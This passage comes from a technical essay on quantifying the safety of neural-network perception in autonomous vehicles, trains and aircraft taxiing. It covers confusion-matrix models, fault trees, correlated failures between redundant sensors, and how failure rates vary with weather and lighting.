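*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* applies the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. From each image, a network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading. The researchers sorted the positions into five bands and the headings into three, and ran the network on 11,108 images with known answers. They recorded the results in confusion matrices, which show how often the network gave each answer for each true state. This is the matrix for the heading, converted to percentages.

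| True heading | Network reports "straight" | Network reports "left" | Network reports "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The network classifies the heading correctly in 70 per cent of images, but its errors are biased. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network often classifies it as heading left, and the controller turns it to the right. The network then detects the right heading only about half the time, so the controller often fails to correct the turn.

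A model checker, the kind of program used for the freight train, can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway, defined as getting more than 8 metres from the centre line. The study shows these probabilities only in graphs, but its tables and program code are enough to work them out by hand. If the aircraft starts in the middle and heading straight, it needs at least three moves to leave. Almost all of the risk comes from one route, off the right-hand side.

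| Move | Probability without guard | Probability with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Centred and straight, but turns right | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| Right of centre and heading right, but goes straight on | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| Near the right edge and heading right, but goes straight on | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| All three in a row | 0.0091 | 0.0039 |

The guard in the last column is a run-time check on the values inside the network. The researchers used 5,554 other images to find combinations of values that accompany large errors. If an image produces one of these combinations, the system discards it and takes another. The guard rejected 1,983 of the 11,108 images. On the rest, the network gave the right position in 66 per cent of cases, compared with 62 per cent without the guard, and the right heading in 76 per cent, compared with 70.

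This improvement is small for each image, but it lowers all three factors in the product, so the probability of leaving the taxiway within three moves falls from 0.9 to 0.4 per cent. Over nine moves, it falls from about 7 to about 4 per cent. No airport would accept either figure, and the model is too coarse to predict how a real aircraft would behave, but the comparison measures the guard's benefit for the aircraft and not just for each image.

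The calculation depends on the test images representing the taxiways and lighting that the aircraft will encounter, and on that mix not changing. The researchers also treat errors in position and heading as independent, to keep the model simple, and assume that successive images are independent too.

The last assumption makes the guard look especially good. The system stops trying only after ten rejected images in a row. Under that assumption, a rejection rate of 17.9 per cent gives this a probability of 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. But if fog caused the first rejection, the next nine images would probably fail the check too.

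### The same miss rate in a tree and in a loop

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the model. A vehicle steers by camera, and its network has a one-in-ten chance of misreading each image, independently of the others. Each misread image moves the vehicle one step towards the edge of the road, and each correctly read image returns it to the middle. Three misread images in a row put it off the road. An engineer wants to know how likely the vehicle is to leave the road within 20 images.

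A static fault tree does not represent the order of events, so the engineer has to decide what to put under the gates. If any misread image counts as a failure, an OR gate over all 20 images gives a failure probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. An AND gate over three misread images gives 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent.

In a loop, the engineer follows the vehicle from one image to the next. Let r(n) be the probability that it is still on the road after n images. The most recent correct reading must then be the last image, the one before it or the one before that, so

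r(n) = 0.9 × r(n − 1) + 0.09 × r(n − 2) + 0.009 × r(n − 3).

The vehicle can't leave the road in fewer than three images, so r(0), r(1) and r(2) are all 1. Repeating the calculation up to n = 20 gives r(20) = 0.984, so the probability that the vehicle leaves the road is 1.6 per cent. This is far from both of the fault tree's answers, although all three calculations use the same miss rate.

An analyst could correct the tree by drawing an AND gate for each of the 18 possible runs of three images and joining these gates with an OR gate. Adding the runs' probabilities gives a slightly conservative estimate of 1.8 per cent. But the analyst has to know how the vehicle moves before drawing the tree, and the method is impractical for a journey with thousands of images.

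It also fails if the vehicle's position affects the network's error rate. On the taxiway, the network reported the correct position in 84 per cent of images taken from the centre but 36 per cent of those taken near the right edge. Suppose the invented network misreads 10 per cent of images in the middle of the road, 20 per cent after one step of drift and 40 per cent after two. The average error rate rises only to about 11 per cent, because the vehicle spends most of its time in the middle, but the probability of leaving the road within 20 images rises from 1.6 to 12 per cent.

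Supporters of failure probabilities can still keep a fault tree for the rest of the system. They could use a loop model to calculate the probability that the vehicle leaves the road, and enter it as one basic event, next to a broken camera or a failed steering motor. The network would then contribute a hazard probability for a stated stretch of driving, which a gate can combine with the probabilities of the other events. But that probability would hold only for the speed, controller and road in the loop model, so engineers would have to recalculate it after changing the steering software, even if the network stayed the same.

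### Fault trees with Bayesian networks

Other researchers keep the fault tree and extend it. Dai (2025), in *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, lists three weaknesses of static trees: an event either happens or doesn't, the structure never changes, and the basic events are normally treated as independent. Dai converts the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show how the probability of each event depends on others. Despite the name, this is not a neural network. Each event has a table giving its probability for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it.

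An ordinary gate becomes a table of zeros and ones. An analyst can replace these with values in between, so that fog makes a miss more likely but not certain. Events can also have more than two states. Dai's network for object detection has four kinds of weather, from sunny to foggy, and four degrees of occlusion (how much of the object is hidden). Arrows lead from both to "failure to detect objects", so bad weather can affect several causes of failure at once.

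Dai took the numbers partly from running a detector on a public driving dataset and partly from the literature and expert judgement. She then assumed that detection had failed and recalculated the probability of each cause. The probability of occlusion rose from 49.5 to 58.7 per cent, and that of bad weather from 37.8 to 45.8 per cent. She calls these two causes the most significant contributors.

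Occlusion was present in 58.7 per cent of the failures, but it was also present in about half of all cases, so the percentage isn't the share of failures that occlusion caused. By Bayes' theorem, failure is about 1.45 times as likely with occlusion as without it. This ratio can help developers decide what to improve, but it doesn't give them a hazard rate, because it would be the same for a detector that fails once in a thousand cases as for one that fails in every second case.

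Her tree also shows why the conversion is necessary. It treats occlusion alone as enough to make detection fail. With a probability of 49.5 per cent for occlusion, an OR gate would mean that the detector fails at least that often.

An earlier study, *Advancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Dai and Kantarci, 2025), does give rates. It analyses a car whose collision rate may be at most 100 FIT, where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours, and reports that perception contributes 46 FIT, more than any other part of the car. These figures come from rates that Dai and Kantarci assigned to the basic events at random, keeping the total within the limit, not from measurements. Perception contributes the most because the tree contains eight perception failures that can each cause a collision alone, compared with three for decision-making and three for motion control, and all of them received similar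 rates.

The study is better understood as a way to divide a failure-rate budget. It allots 6.5 FIT to failing to detect an existing object, or about one failure every 150 million hours. A developer would still have to show that a detector could meet this target. Judging by the road-hazard model, the target might also be stricter than necessary if most misses are harmless.

Neither hybrid represents how a situation changes over time. Dai leaves this to future work with dynamic Bayesian networks. Her current model can represent how fog affects the chance of a miss, but not whether three misses are scattered or in a row.

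Edge Case Research's *Quantitative fault tree analysis (qFTA) for autonomous systems* (2024), a set of slides from a safety company, also changes the basic events, replacing the single failure probability with a histogram of the times between failures, taken from simulations and real driving. The company considers a single probability adequate for hardware but not for software or learned components. A program repeatedly draws values from the histograms and passes them up through the gates, so the result at the top is a spread of probabilities.

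A histogram shows whether a detector fails at regular intervals or in bursts, which an average rate does not. The company can also compare histograms from simulation and from the road to see whether the simulator is realistic. But according to the slides, the method depends on the quality of the tree, which may be missing unknown triggers of failure, and there is no clear way to decide how small the difference between two histograms must be to count as safe.

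## Whether failures are independent

Pai's warning system and the freight-train detector both meet their limits by multiplying error probabilities, Pai's across images of the same sign and the train's across channels that monitor the same track. Pai's network misses one image in ten, but the calculation gives a component that misses about 5 signs in 100,000. Each of the freight train's channels misses 4 per cent of obstacles, but the calculated rate for six together is one hazard in three billion hours. The multiplication does not make the networks themselves more accurate, and it is valid only if the errors are independent.

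### Twelve images of one sign

If the images are completely dependent, so that the network misses a sign in all twelve or in none, the system fails to confirm 10 per cent of signs. That is 500 times the limit of 0.0002. Pai doesn't give this figure, but it follows from his numbers.

Real images lie between the two extremes. Engineers can describe how strongly two errors depend on each other with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. If each error has probability p, then

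P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

For twelve images, they can use a beta-binomial model. It gives each sign its own miss probability, low for a clean sign and high for a dirty one, and assumes that each image of that sign is missed independently with that probability. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this model as an alternative to the binomial one when a car's sensor errors depend on each other. For Pai's system, with an average miss rate of 0.1 and the six-of-twelve rule, the model gives these results.

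| Correlation between images of a sign | Chance of missing an image after missing another | Probability that the system does not confirm the sign | Compared with the limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.00005 | one quarter |
| 0.01 | 10.9% | 0.00018 | just below |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.008 | 40 times |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.07 | 360 times |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 500 times |

The system stays within its limit only if the correlation between failures is no higher than about 0.01. The true correlation is probably much higher, because the images are roughly a tenth of a second apart and show the same sign in the same light.

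Pai assumes independence only to set requirements, and testers must check the finished component without that assumption. In his view, the requirements meet the safety objective "by construction", and a network will also meet it if testers find that it satisfies every requirement.

This is true, but only because the limit per sign is itself a requirement. Meeting the limit per image doesn't ensure that the system meets the limit per sign. Suppose two developers each deliver a network that misses 10 per cent of images. One network's misses are scattered, while the other's all fall on dirty signs. Both networks meet the requirement that Pai derived, but the second leaves the system 500 times over its limit. Testers who count whole signs will notice this, so Pai's scheme as a whole still works, but by then the second developer has trained a network to a target that didn't keep the system within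 its limit.

A more useful specification would also limit clustering. If the network misses a few signs in every image of them and its other misses are scattered, the scattered misses account for 0.00005 of the permitted 0.0002. The remaining 0.00015 allows about one sign in 6,700 to be missed every time. A developer could look for such signs during training.

No single correlation fits all conditions, however. Salay and colleagues use a separate formula for each set of conditions to relate errors in single images to sequences of errors. In their example, repeated errors in locating an oncoming car lead to a wrong estimate of its speed. Rain or snow may cause such errors in one image after another, so a formula that holds on a dry day may be wrong in a storm.

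### Three modules on one train

The freight-train design depends even more on independent failures than Pai's system does. If all six of its channels always missed the same obstacles, the hazard rate would be 33,000 times the limit, compared with 500 times for Pai's system. The train's limit of 10⁻⁷ hazards per hour, at two demands a day, allows about 1.2 missed obstacles per million demands. A single module of two channels misses 1,600 per million. The design therefore meets its limit only if, in at most about 1 in 1,300 of a module's failures, both other modules miss the same obstacle.

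Gleirscher and colleagues don't calculate this share, but it follows from their inputs and a method that hardware engineers already use. The common-cause fraction, usually written β, is the share of a unit's failures whose cause disables all the redundant units at once. In the earlier example of two shut-off valves, it was one in ten. If q is the failure probability of one module, then

P(all three fail) ≈ β × q + ((1 − β) × q)³.

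With q = 0.0016, the second term is about 4 in a billion, so the result depends almost entirely on the first term. Setting β × 0.0016 equal to 1.2 in a million gives a β of 0.00075, or 1 in 1,300. If the modules shared 1 per cent of their failures, the hazard rate would be 13 times the limit. At the valves' 10 per cent, it would be 130 times the limit. Adding the second and third modules would then make the train only ten times safer than one module alone.

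The design also multiplies probabilities inside each module, so the tolerance for shared misses is even smaller per channel. At most about 1 in 33,000 of a channel's misses may be shared by all six channels.

Six cameras on the same train, pointing at the same track in the same light, seem unlikely to stay below these fractions. Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, but they present this as an improvement to a design that already meets its limit.

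### Testing what each channel looks at

Gleirscher and colleagues argue for independence rather than simply assuming it. They reason that the two channels could fail together only if they evaluated images in a similar way, because the channels have separate hardware and can detect fog or snow. They propose a statistical test meant to reveal such a similarity.

The test uses a published method that explains a classifier's answer by finding a small set of pixels essential to it. Testers run both channels on the same images in the same order. For each image and channel, they record a grid with ones for essential pixels and zeros for the rest. They then apply a chi-squared test, which compares how often two things occur together with how often they would if they were independent. If the test finds a dependence, the developers retrain the network on different data or change its structure. If it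 doesn't, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the two channels' misses are independent too, and multiply their probabilities. Peleska and colleagues repeat this argument in their longer report.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because two channels can fail on the same obstacle for different reasons. One channel might recognise people by their legs and the other by their head and shoulders. They would rely on different pixels, but both would miss a person in dark clothes in an unlit cutting, where neither feature stands out. Neither channel would report a fault, because the image isn't foggy or blank.

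The test might also reject good channels. If a cow is on the left of the image, two working detectors should both rely on pixels on the left. Their grids would then be strongly dependent because both channels had found the cow.

Testers could apply the chi-squared test to the misses instead. Suppose each channel misses 400 of 10,000 test obstacles. If the misses were independent, both channels would miss about 16 of the same obstacles. If testers count 60, the chi-squared statistic is about 131, well above the 3.84 needed for evidence of dependence at the usual 5 per cent level. The correlation between the channels' misses is 0.11, and the module misses 0.6 per cent of obstacles instead of the 0.16 per cent expected under independence.

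The count of 60 also gives the module's miss probability directly, so an engineer can put 0.006 into a fault tree without assuming anything about independence. Counting works for two channels but not for three modules, which may all miss the same obstacle only about once in a million demands. At that rate there are hardly any joint failures to count, so engineers multiply the modules' individual miss probabilities instead.

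### Several versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped for the same benefit from redundancy. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the programs' outputs. Chen and Avizienis proposed it as a software equivalent of redundant hardware. If the teams make different mistakes, the correct versions should outvote most of them.

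In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs fail independently. They ran 27 versions of one program, which students had written independently, on a million inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that versions failed on the same input significantly more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson later found that a few categories of fault accounted for most of these joint failures.

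Eckhardt and Lee had already published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They let θ(x) stand for the probability that a version picked at random fails on input x, which makes θ a measure of how difficult that input is. Even if the teams never speak to each other, the probability that two versions both fail on a random input is

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance is positive unless every input is equally difficult, so independent development doesn't by itself make failures independent.

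Suppose, as an invented example for the freight train, that nine out of ten obstacles are easy and each channel misses 1 per cent of them, while one in ten is hard and each channel misses 31 per cent of those. Each channel's average miss rate is still 4 per cent. The channels share no hardware, code or way of processing images, and for any single obstacle they fail independently of each other. Two channels nevertheless both miss 0.97 per cent of obstacles, six times the rate if failures were independent across all obstacles. All six channels miss 89 obstacles in a million, so the hazard rate is 74 times the limit.

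The hard obstacles can be rarer than this and still matter. If 1 obstacle in 100 is of a kind that each channel misses 22 per cent of the time, those obstacles alone bring the system almost to its limit. A group that small would be hard to detect from the channels' average miss rate.

In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each input then has a separate difficulty for each method, and the covariance of the two difficulties replaces the variance in the formula. The covariance can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. Two versions developed by different methods then fail together less often than independent ones would. According to the 2014 survey *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity*, Littlewood and Miller showed that diversity in development decisions is very likely to make programs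 behave differently.

Two sensors that have trouble with different obstacles can fail together less often than independence would predict. This is the best theoretical argument for pairing a camera with a different kind of sensor. Suppose a camera misses 31 per cent of one tenth of the obstacles, a radar misses 31 per cent of a different tenth, and each misses 1 per cent of the rest. If their misses are independent within each of these groups, the share of obstacles that both miss is 0.07 per cent, less than half the 0.16 per cent that overall independence would give.

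Separately developed versions of a program can still share faults if they are built from the same flawed specification. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* cites earlier work that identified ambiguities and omissions in the specification as important sources of shared faults. Neural networks with different architectures or sensors can also share faults if their training data has the same gaps.

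### Correlation between neural networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measured how often two networks with the same task make errors on the same image. They used two standard datasets, one of handwritten letters and one of small photographs of animals and machines. They varied whether the networks had the same training data, architecture and method of choosing the starting weights, and repeated each run ten times.

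Networks trained on the same data had an error correlation of 0.71 on the letters and about 0.74 on the photographs. Using separate training data reduced these correlations to 0.58 and about 0.66. Changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Chi-squared tests on the errors rejected independence in every case.

When everything about the networks differed, each misread about 10.4 per cent of the letters. If their errors were independent, two such networks would both misread 1.1 per cent of the letters. At a correlation of 0.58, the formula gives 6.5 per cent, so the second network correctly reads fewer than four in ten of the letters that the first misreads.

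Gottschalk and colleagues then checked whether difficulty alone explains the correlation, as it would under Eckhardt and Lee's model. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. Among the most uncertain images, the correlation between networks with separate training data fell to about 0.25, which was still too high for independence. Among the most certain images, it was close to 1. Networks therefore share nearly all of their confident errors, which is a problem for monitors that rely on a network's own confidence.

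They also tried to train networks to fail on different images by adding a penalty for shared errors. This could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. Groups of up to five networks still performed far worse than independence would predict. Using different views of three-dimensional digits to simulate separate sensors reduced the correlation more efficiently, but still not enough to reach the predicted performance.

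The networks were small, with simple tasks and high error rates, and Gottschalk and colleagues warn that the results don't apply directly to real cameras, lidar and radar. But the results weaken the case for one option that Gleirscher and colleagues allow, a module made of two differently trained networks. If the two networks' failures had a correlation of 0.58 and each network missed 4 per cent of obstacles, the module would miss 2.4 per cent, 15 times the assumed figure.

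Even a tiny correlation between failures removes most of the benefit of a second channel when each channel rarely fails. Two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands fail together once in a million. At a correlation of 0.01, they fail together 11 times in a million. To keep most of the benefit, the correlation must be about as small as the failure probability of a single channel. Gottschalk and colleagues note that correlations as low as 0.01 are rare in nature.

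Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing the correlation between two channels' failures is small enough takes about as much test data as measuring the failure probability of the whole system directly. Engineers usually assume independence to avoid that direct test, so they gain nothing unless they have other good evidence that the failures are independent.

### Camera, lidar and radar

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) gives physical reasons to expect different sensors to fail independently. Radar works well in bad weather, but irrelevant metal objects can cause errors. Cameras don't have this problem with metal objects but work poorly in bad weather. Fog, heavy rain and snow also impair lidar, but the paper argues that cameras and lidar make different mistakes in these conditions. The camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may report one that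 isn't there because particles in the air reflect its pulses.

The argument is plausible for radar and weaker for lidar, since a lidar can also miss objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) counted how often a lidar miss coincides with a camera miss. They ran one network on camera images and another on lidar data from nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and checked which of 187,544 labelled objects each network found.

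| Distance | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both would miss if independent | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |

Cao and colleagues don't calculate the figures for independent misses, which are the products of the two networks' miss rates. At every distance, the networks share more misses than they would if their misses were independent. The correlation between their misses is 0.40 over all objects and 0.16 for objects within 10 metres, so distance is only part of what makes an object hard for both networks.

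The data also support Littlewood and Miller's idea that different methods tend to fail on different inputs. The camera network alone found 16.8 per cent of traffic cones, which are small and reflect few laser pulses, but only 2.9 per cent of trucks. However, both networks missed 82 per cent of distant pedestrians with few lidar points on them.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) calculates how much of the gain expected from independent failures a voter achieves. The same measure can be applied to the two sensors. A voter that accepts a detection from either network would reduce the lidar network's misses from 39.8 to 31.2 per cent. If failures were independent, the figure would be 21.3 per cent, so the voter achieves a little under half of the expected gain. Within 10 metres, it achieves about four fifths.

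These miss rates are high partly because many of the objects are distant or partly hidden, so a car may not need to detect them yet. Cao and colleagues also count an object as missed if the network's box overlaps too little with the true one, and they stress that the numbers change with the choice of networks. An engineer therefore shouldn't copy a correlation of 0.16 into the fault tree of another system. But if two channels that each miss 4 per cent of obstacles had that correlation, both would miss the same obstacle about 0.8 per cent of the time, about five times the rate for independent channels.

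Cao and colleagues didn't test radar, so their results can't confirm or refute the claim that radar and camera errors are unrelated. Even if the physical argument for radar is right, it covers only what happens at the sensors. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) finds the independence assumption reasonable for isolated environmental conditions, such as sunlight that blinds a camera but not a radar. It warns that the assumption can fail to hold for software and calibration faults.

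Software can freeze or delay sensor data before the system combines them. If a shared computer delays both the camera and the radar data by half a second, a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 7 metres before either channel reports a pedestrian who has just stepped into the road. A calibration fault causes errors when the system converts each sensor's measurements into common coordinates. After a knock to the sensor mount, the camera and the radar may both detect the pedestrian but report positions two metres apart. Each sensor appears to work normally, and a voter that requires two channels to agree on a position may discard both detections.

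## How performance changes with operating conditions

Miss rates such as the 4 per cent in the freight-train calculation are averages. A camera with that average may miss hardly anything on a clear morning and a third of all obstacles in fog. An engineer who enters 4 per cent in a fault tree therefore also assumes how often the train will run in fog, usually without writing the assumption down.

### Weighting the conditions

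If a list of conditions covers all of a system's use without overlaps, the overall failure probability is

P(failure) = Σ share(c) × P(failure in c), summed over every condition c.

Here share(c) is the proportion of demands that occur in condition c. Pai's failure probability is the same kind of sum, but over single images instead of groups.

Suppose a network misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 in good conditions and 1 in 10 in bad ones.

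| Share of demands in bad conditions | Misses in good conditions, per demand | Misses in bad conditions, per demand | Overall miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| 5% | 0.0001 | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |

When bad conditions grow from 0.1 to 1 per cent of demands, the overall probability of failure rises more than fivefold, although the network is unchanged. A foggy winter or a new route along a river could make bad conditions that much more common. If the limit were 0.0005 per demand, the system would meet it before the increase but not after.

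An average of 0.0002 also doesn't match the true figure for any actual journey, which is half the average in good conditions and 500 times the average in fog. Aviation's quantitative safety objective is an average, so engineers may legitimately average over flights to show that they meet it. But the average doesn't help an operator decide whether to run the system on a foggy morning.

Relying on the overall miss rate can also lead developers to improve performance in the wrong conditions. When 1 per cent of demands occur in bad conditions, those demands account for about 91 per cent of the misses. Halving the miss rate in good conditions would lower the overall rate from 0.0011 to 0.00105, while halving the miss rate in bad conditions would lower the overall rate to 0.0006.

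A fault tree can represent this dependence on operating conditions. The analyst uses an AND gate to join fog, as an enabling condition, to "miss in fog", does the same for every other condition, and combines the results under one OR gate. With redundant channels, the analyst has to multiply the channels' miss probabilities within each condition before averaging across conditions, because the same bad weather can affect several channels at once.

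### A pedestrian detector by weather and time of day

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, separated a real detector's results by condition. They trained YOLOv12, a recent version of a widely used object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 driving images labelled by weather and time of day, and counted how many of the people in the validation images the detector found.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
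|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The last two columns come from subjective logic, a method of calculating with probabilities that keeps track of how much evidence supports them. With r successes and s failures, the formulas are

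estimate = (r + 1)/(r + s + 2) and uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The method adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real counts, which makes a noticeable difference only when there are few real cases. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people, or 23 per cent, and the estimated recall is 6/24, or 25 per cent. The images from foggy nights contained only one truck, which the detector missed. Dividing successes by cases would give a recall of zero for trucks, but the formula gives one third, with an uncertainty of two thirds.

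The recall figure for fog is rough because it comes from only 22 cases. If those cases were independent, a 95 per cent range would be about 10 to 44 per cent, but they may not be, because several of the people may appear in the same photograph. Even the top of that range is well below the recall in clear daylight, so the detector is very probably worse in fog.

This does not show in the pooled recall because people in fog at dawn or dusk make up only 0.09 per cent of the total. If the detector had missed all 22 of them, the pooled recall would still be 0.653. If a fleet met a tenth of its pedestrians in such fog, and the other conditions kept their relative proportions, the recall would be about 0.61.

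Herd and colleagues also combined the separate estimates into one, weighting each by how often its condition occurred in the images. The recall was again 0.653, necessarily, because the images and weights were the same. But the uncertainty for people was 21 times that of the pooled estimate, and the ratio ranged from 15 to 25 across the four kinds of object they report. They conclude that the pooled estimate may be overconfident because it assumes constant conditions.

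We can learn little about the detector from the size of that increase, because dividing the same evidence into 15 groups, such as five kinds of weather at three times of day, raises the average of this uncertainty measure about fifteenfold whatever the network does. The measure is also not a margin of error for the average recall. If the test images had the same mix of conditions as real driving, dividing them would leave the average just as well supported as before. The larger value is useful as a warning that some groups contain very little evidence, which matters once the mix changes.

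### Assigning evidence to conditions

The method is meant for data from the road. A developer can run a detector in shadow mode, where it processes live images without influencing the vehicle, and count its successes and failures. But the car may be unable to determine with certainty which operating condition it is in.

When the operating condition is uncertain, Herd and colleagues split each observation among the possible conditions according to their probabilities. If the car assigns an 80 per cent probability to fog and 20 per cent to clear weather when the detector misses someone, the miss counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 in clear weather. In a simulation of 5,000 cycles with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day, the estimates approached the failure rates the researchers had set. This confirms that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test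 the splitting, because the simulation always gave the car its actual condition.

Splitting each result between fog and clear weather makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Suppose the true recall is 25 per cent in fog and 65 per cent in clear weather, and the car meets 100 people in scenes that it rates as 80 per cent likely to be foggy. If the rating is right on average, 80 people are in fog, where the detector finds 20, and 20 are in clear weather, where it finds 13. The rule assigns 0.8 of each of the 33 successes and 67 failures to fog, so recall in fog appears to be 33 per cent instead of 25. The rule does not account for a success being more likely than a failure to come from a clear scene.

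Outright mistakes about the weather can do more damage. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved evidence from clear days into the groups for snowy nights and foggy dawns. The snowy group changed moderately because it already held plenty of evidence, while even small transfers visibly changed the foggy group. Based on their counts, wrongly adding 1 per cent of the people from clear days, about 42, to the 22 in fog would double the estimated recall in fog to about 0.5.

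They consider the method robust because the order of the conditions from safest to most dangerous stayed the same, and they argue that mistakes of this kind don't lead to falsely precise figures. The second claim is doubtful. In this example, their own formula would lower the uncertainty for fog from 0.083 to 0.03, because the group would seem to contain three times as much evidence. A safety engineer would see a recall that is too high and trust it more than the evidence justifies.

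The method also assumes a constant failure rate within each condition. Herd and colleagues point out that misses may cluster within a condition, for example on people in dark clothing at night. The failure rate for "clear, night" is then an average that depends on how many people wear dark clothes. An engineer can divide the condition further, but the same problem recurs at every level until the conditions are as detailed as the images themselves.

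### Bright and dark taxiways

For a vehicle that steers by camera, the order in which conditions occur matters as well as the share of each. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) returned to the Boeing network that keeps a taxiing aircraft near the centre line. They divided its test images into bright and dark, and the network classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images and 54 per cent of the dark ones.

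Separating the bright images from the dark ones also explains much of the network's bias towards reporting "left". When the aircraft was in the middle and heading straight, the network gave the right answer for 964 bright images and reported a left heading for 44. For dark images, it gave the right answer for 499 and reported a left heading for 621. An engineer who saw only the combined results might have corrected the controller for a bias that hardly exists in bright conditions.

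Watson and colleagues built a separate error model for each kind of lighting, using confusion matrices as in the earlier taxiing study. They then summarised a stretch of 20 steps in constant light by two sets of numbers. One gives the probability of leaving the taxiway during the stretch, for each starting position. The other gives the probabilities of ending the stretch in each position that is still on the taxiway. To join two stretches, the engineer calculates

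P(leaving) = P(leaving in stretch 1) + Σ P(ending stretch 1 in s) × P(leaving in stretch 2 from s),

summed over every position s.

A small example from the paper has two positions, which one can think of as the centre and the edge. From the centre, the vehicle leaves the road with a probability of 0.1 per stretch, ends at the edge with 0.2 and ends in the centre with 0.7. From the edge, it leaves with a probability of 0.2. Starting in the centre, the probability of leaving within two stretches is therefore

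0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.21.

Engineers need to analyse each kind of stretch only once and can then join the summaries in any order. For two stretches, the aircraft had these probabilities of leaving the taxiway or turning too far from the taxiway's direction.

| Light in the two stretches | Start in the middle, heading straight | Start at the far right |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 21.5% |
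| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 45.2% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 61.3% |
| Light drawn at random for every step | 30.7% | 39.9% |

Each figure is the worst case when the stated starting point has a probability of at least 90 per cent and the remaining probability is distributed as unfavourably as possible.

The last row shows the result of using a single error model for all images. For an aircraft that starts in the middle, the result is 30.7 per cent, which is ten times the figure for a bright taxiway and little more than half the figure for a dark one. The single model is inaccurate because light doesn't change at random from one image to the next. In a dark stretch, misleading images come one after another, and the aircraft drifts further before a correct reading brings it back.

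Darkness is also more dangerous at the beginning than at the end, at least for an aircraft that starts on the centreline. This is probably because the aircraft enters the bright stretch off centre and may still leave the taxiway there.

An airport could weight these figures by its own operational profile. If 95 in 100 taxi movements were bright throughout and 5 were dark throughout, the probability would be 0.95 × 3.0 + 0.05 × 55.1, or 5.6 per cent. About half of that would come from the dark movements.

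When nobody knows the order of the conditions in advance, Watson and colleagues offer a bound instead. The engineer looks for a range of starting situations from which no stretch, bright or dark, has a risk above some value ε, and which the aircraft is again in after any stretch that it completes. The risk over k stretches is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The bound holds for every sequence, so no operational profile is needed, but the worst condition determines the result. If all stretches are bright, an ε of 0.01 is possible, and the risk over five stretches is at most 4.9 per cent. If any stretch may be dark, the ε they found is 0.306, and the bound for five stretches is 84 per cent.

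Watson and colleagues advise against taking the probabilities at face value, because the model divides positions and headings into a few coarse steps. It also has only two light conditions, bright and dark, and switches abruptly between them, while dusk falls gradually. The comparison between bright and dark is more reliable than any single probability.

### Dividing the domain by risk

Dividing operating conditions into two kinds of light, or five kinds of weather at three times of day, may still be too coarse. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (Schleiß, Hagiwara and colleagues, 2022) proposes a finer division called a μODD (ODD stands for operational design domain). The method starts from the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle and breaks it down into performance targets for the individual learned components. It then divides the possible inputs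 into areas and distributes testing among them according to risk, since nobody can test everything.

The two-condition example shows why this makes sense. Suppose the limit is 0.0002 misses per demand and bad conditions make up 1 per cent of demands. A miss rate of 1 in 10,000 in good conditions uses up about half of the limit. The rest allows a miss rate of about 1 in 100 in bad conditions. The two targets differ by a factor of 100, and the developer can see that the network's miss rate of 1 in 10 in bad conditions is ten times too high. A company that tested in proportion to normal driving would do only 1 per cent of its tests in the conditions where 91 per cent of the misses occur.

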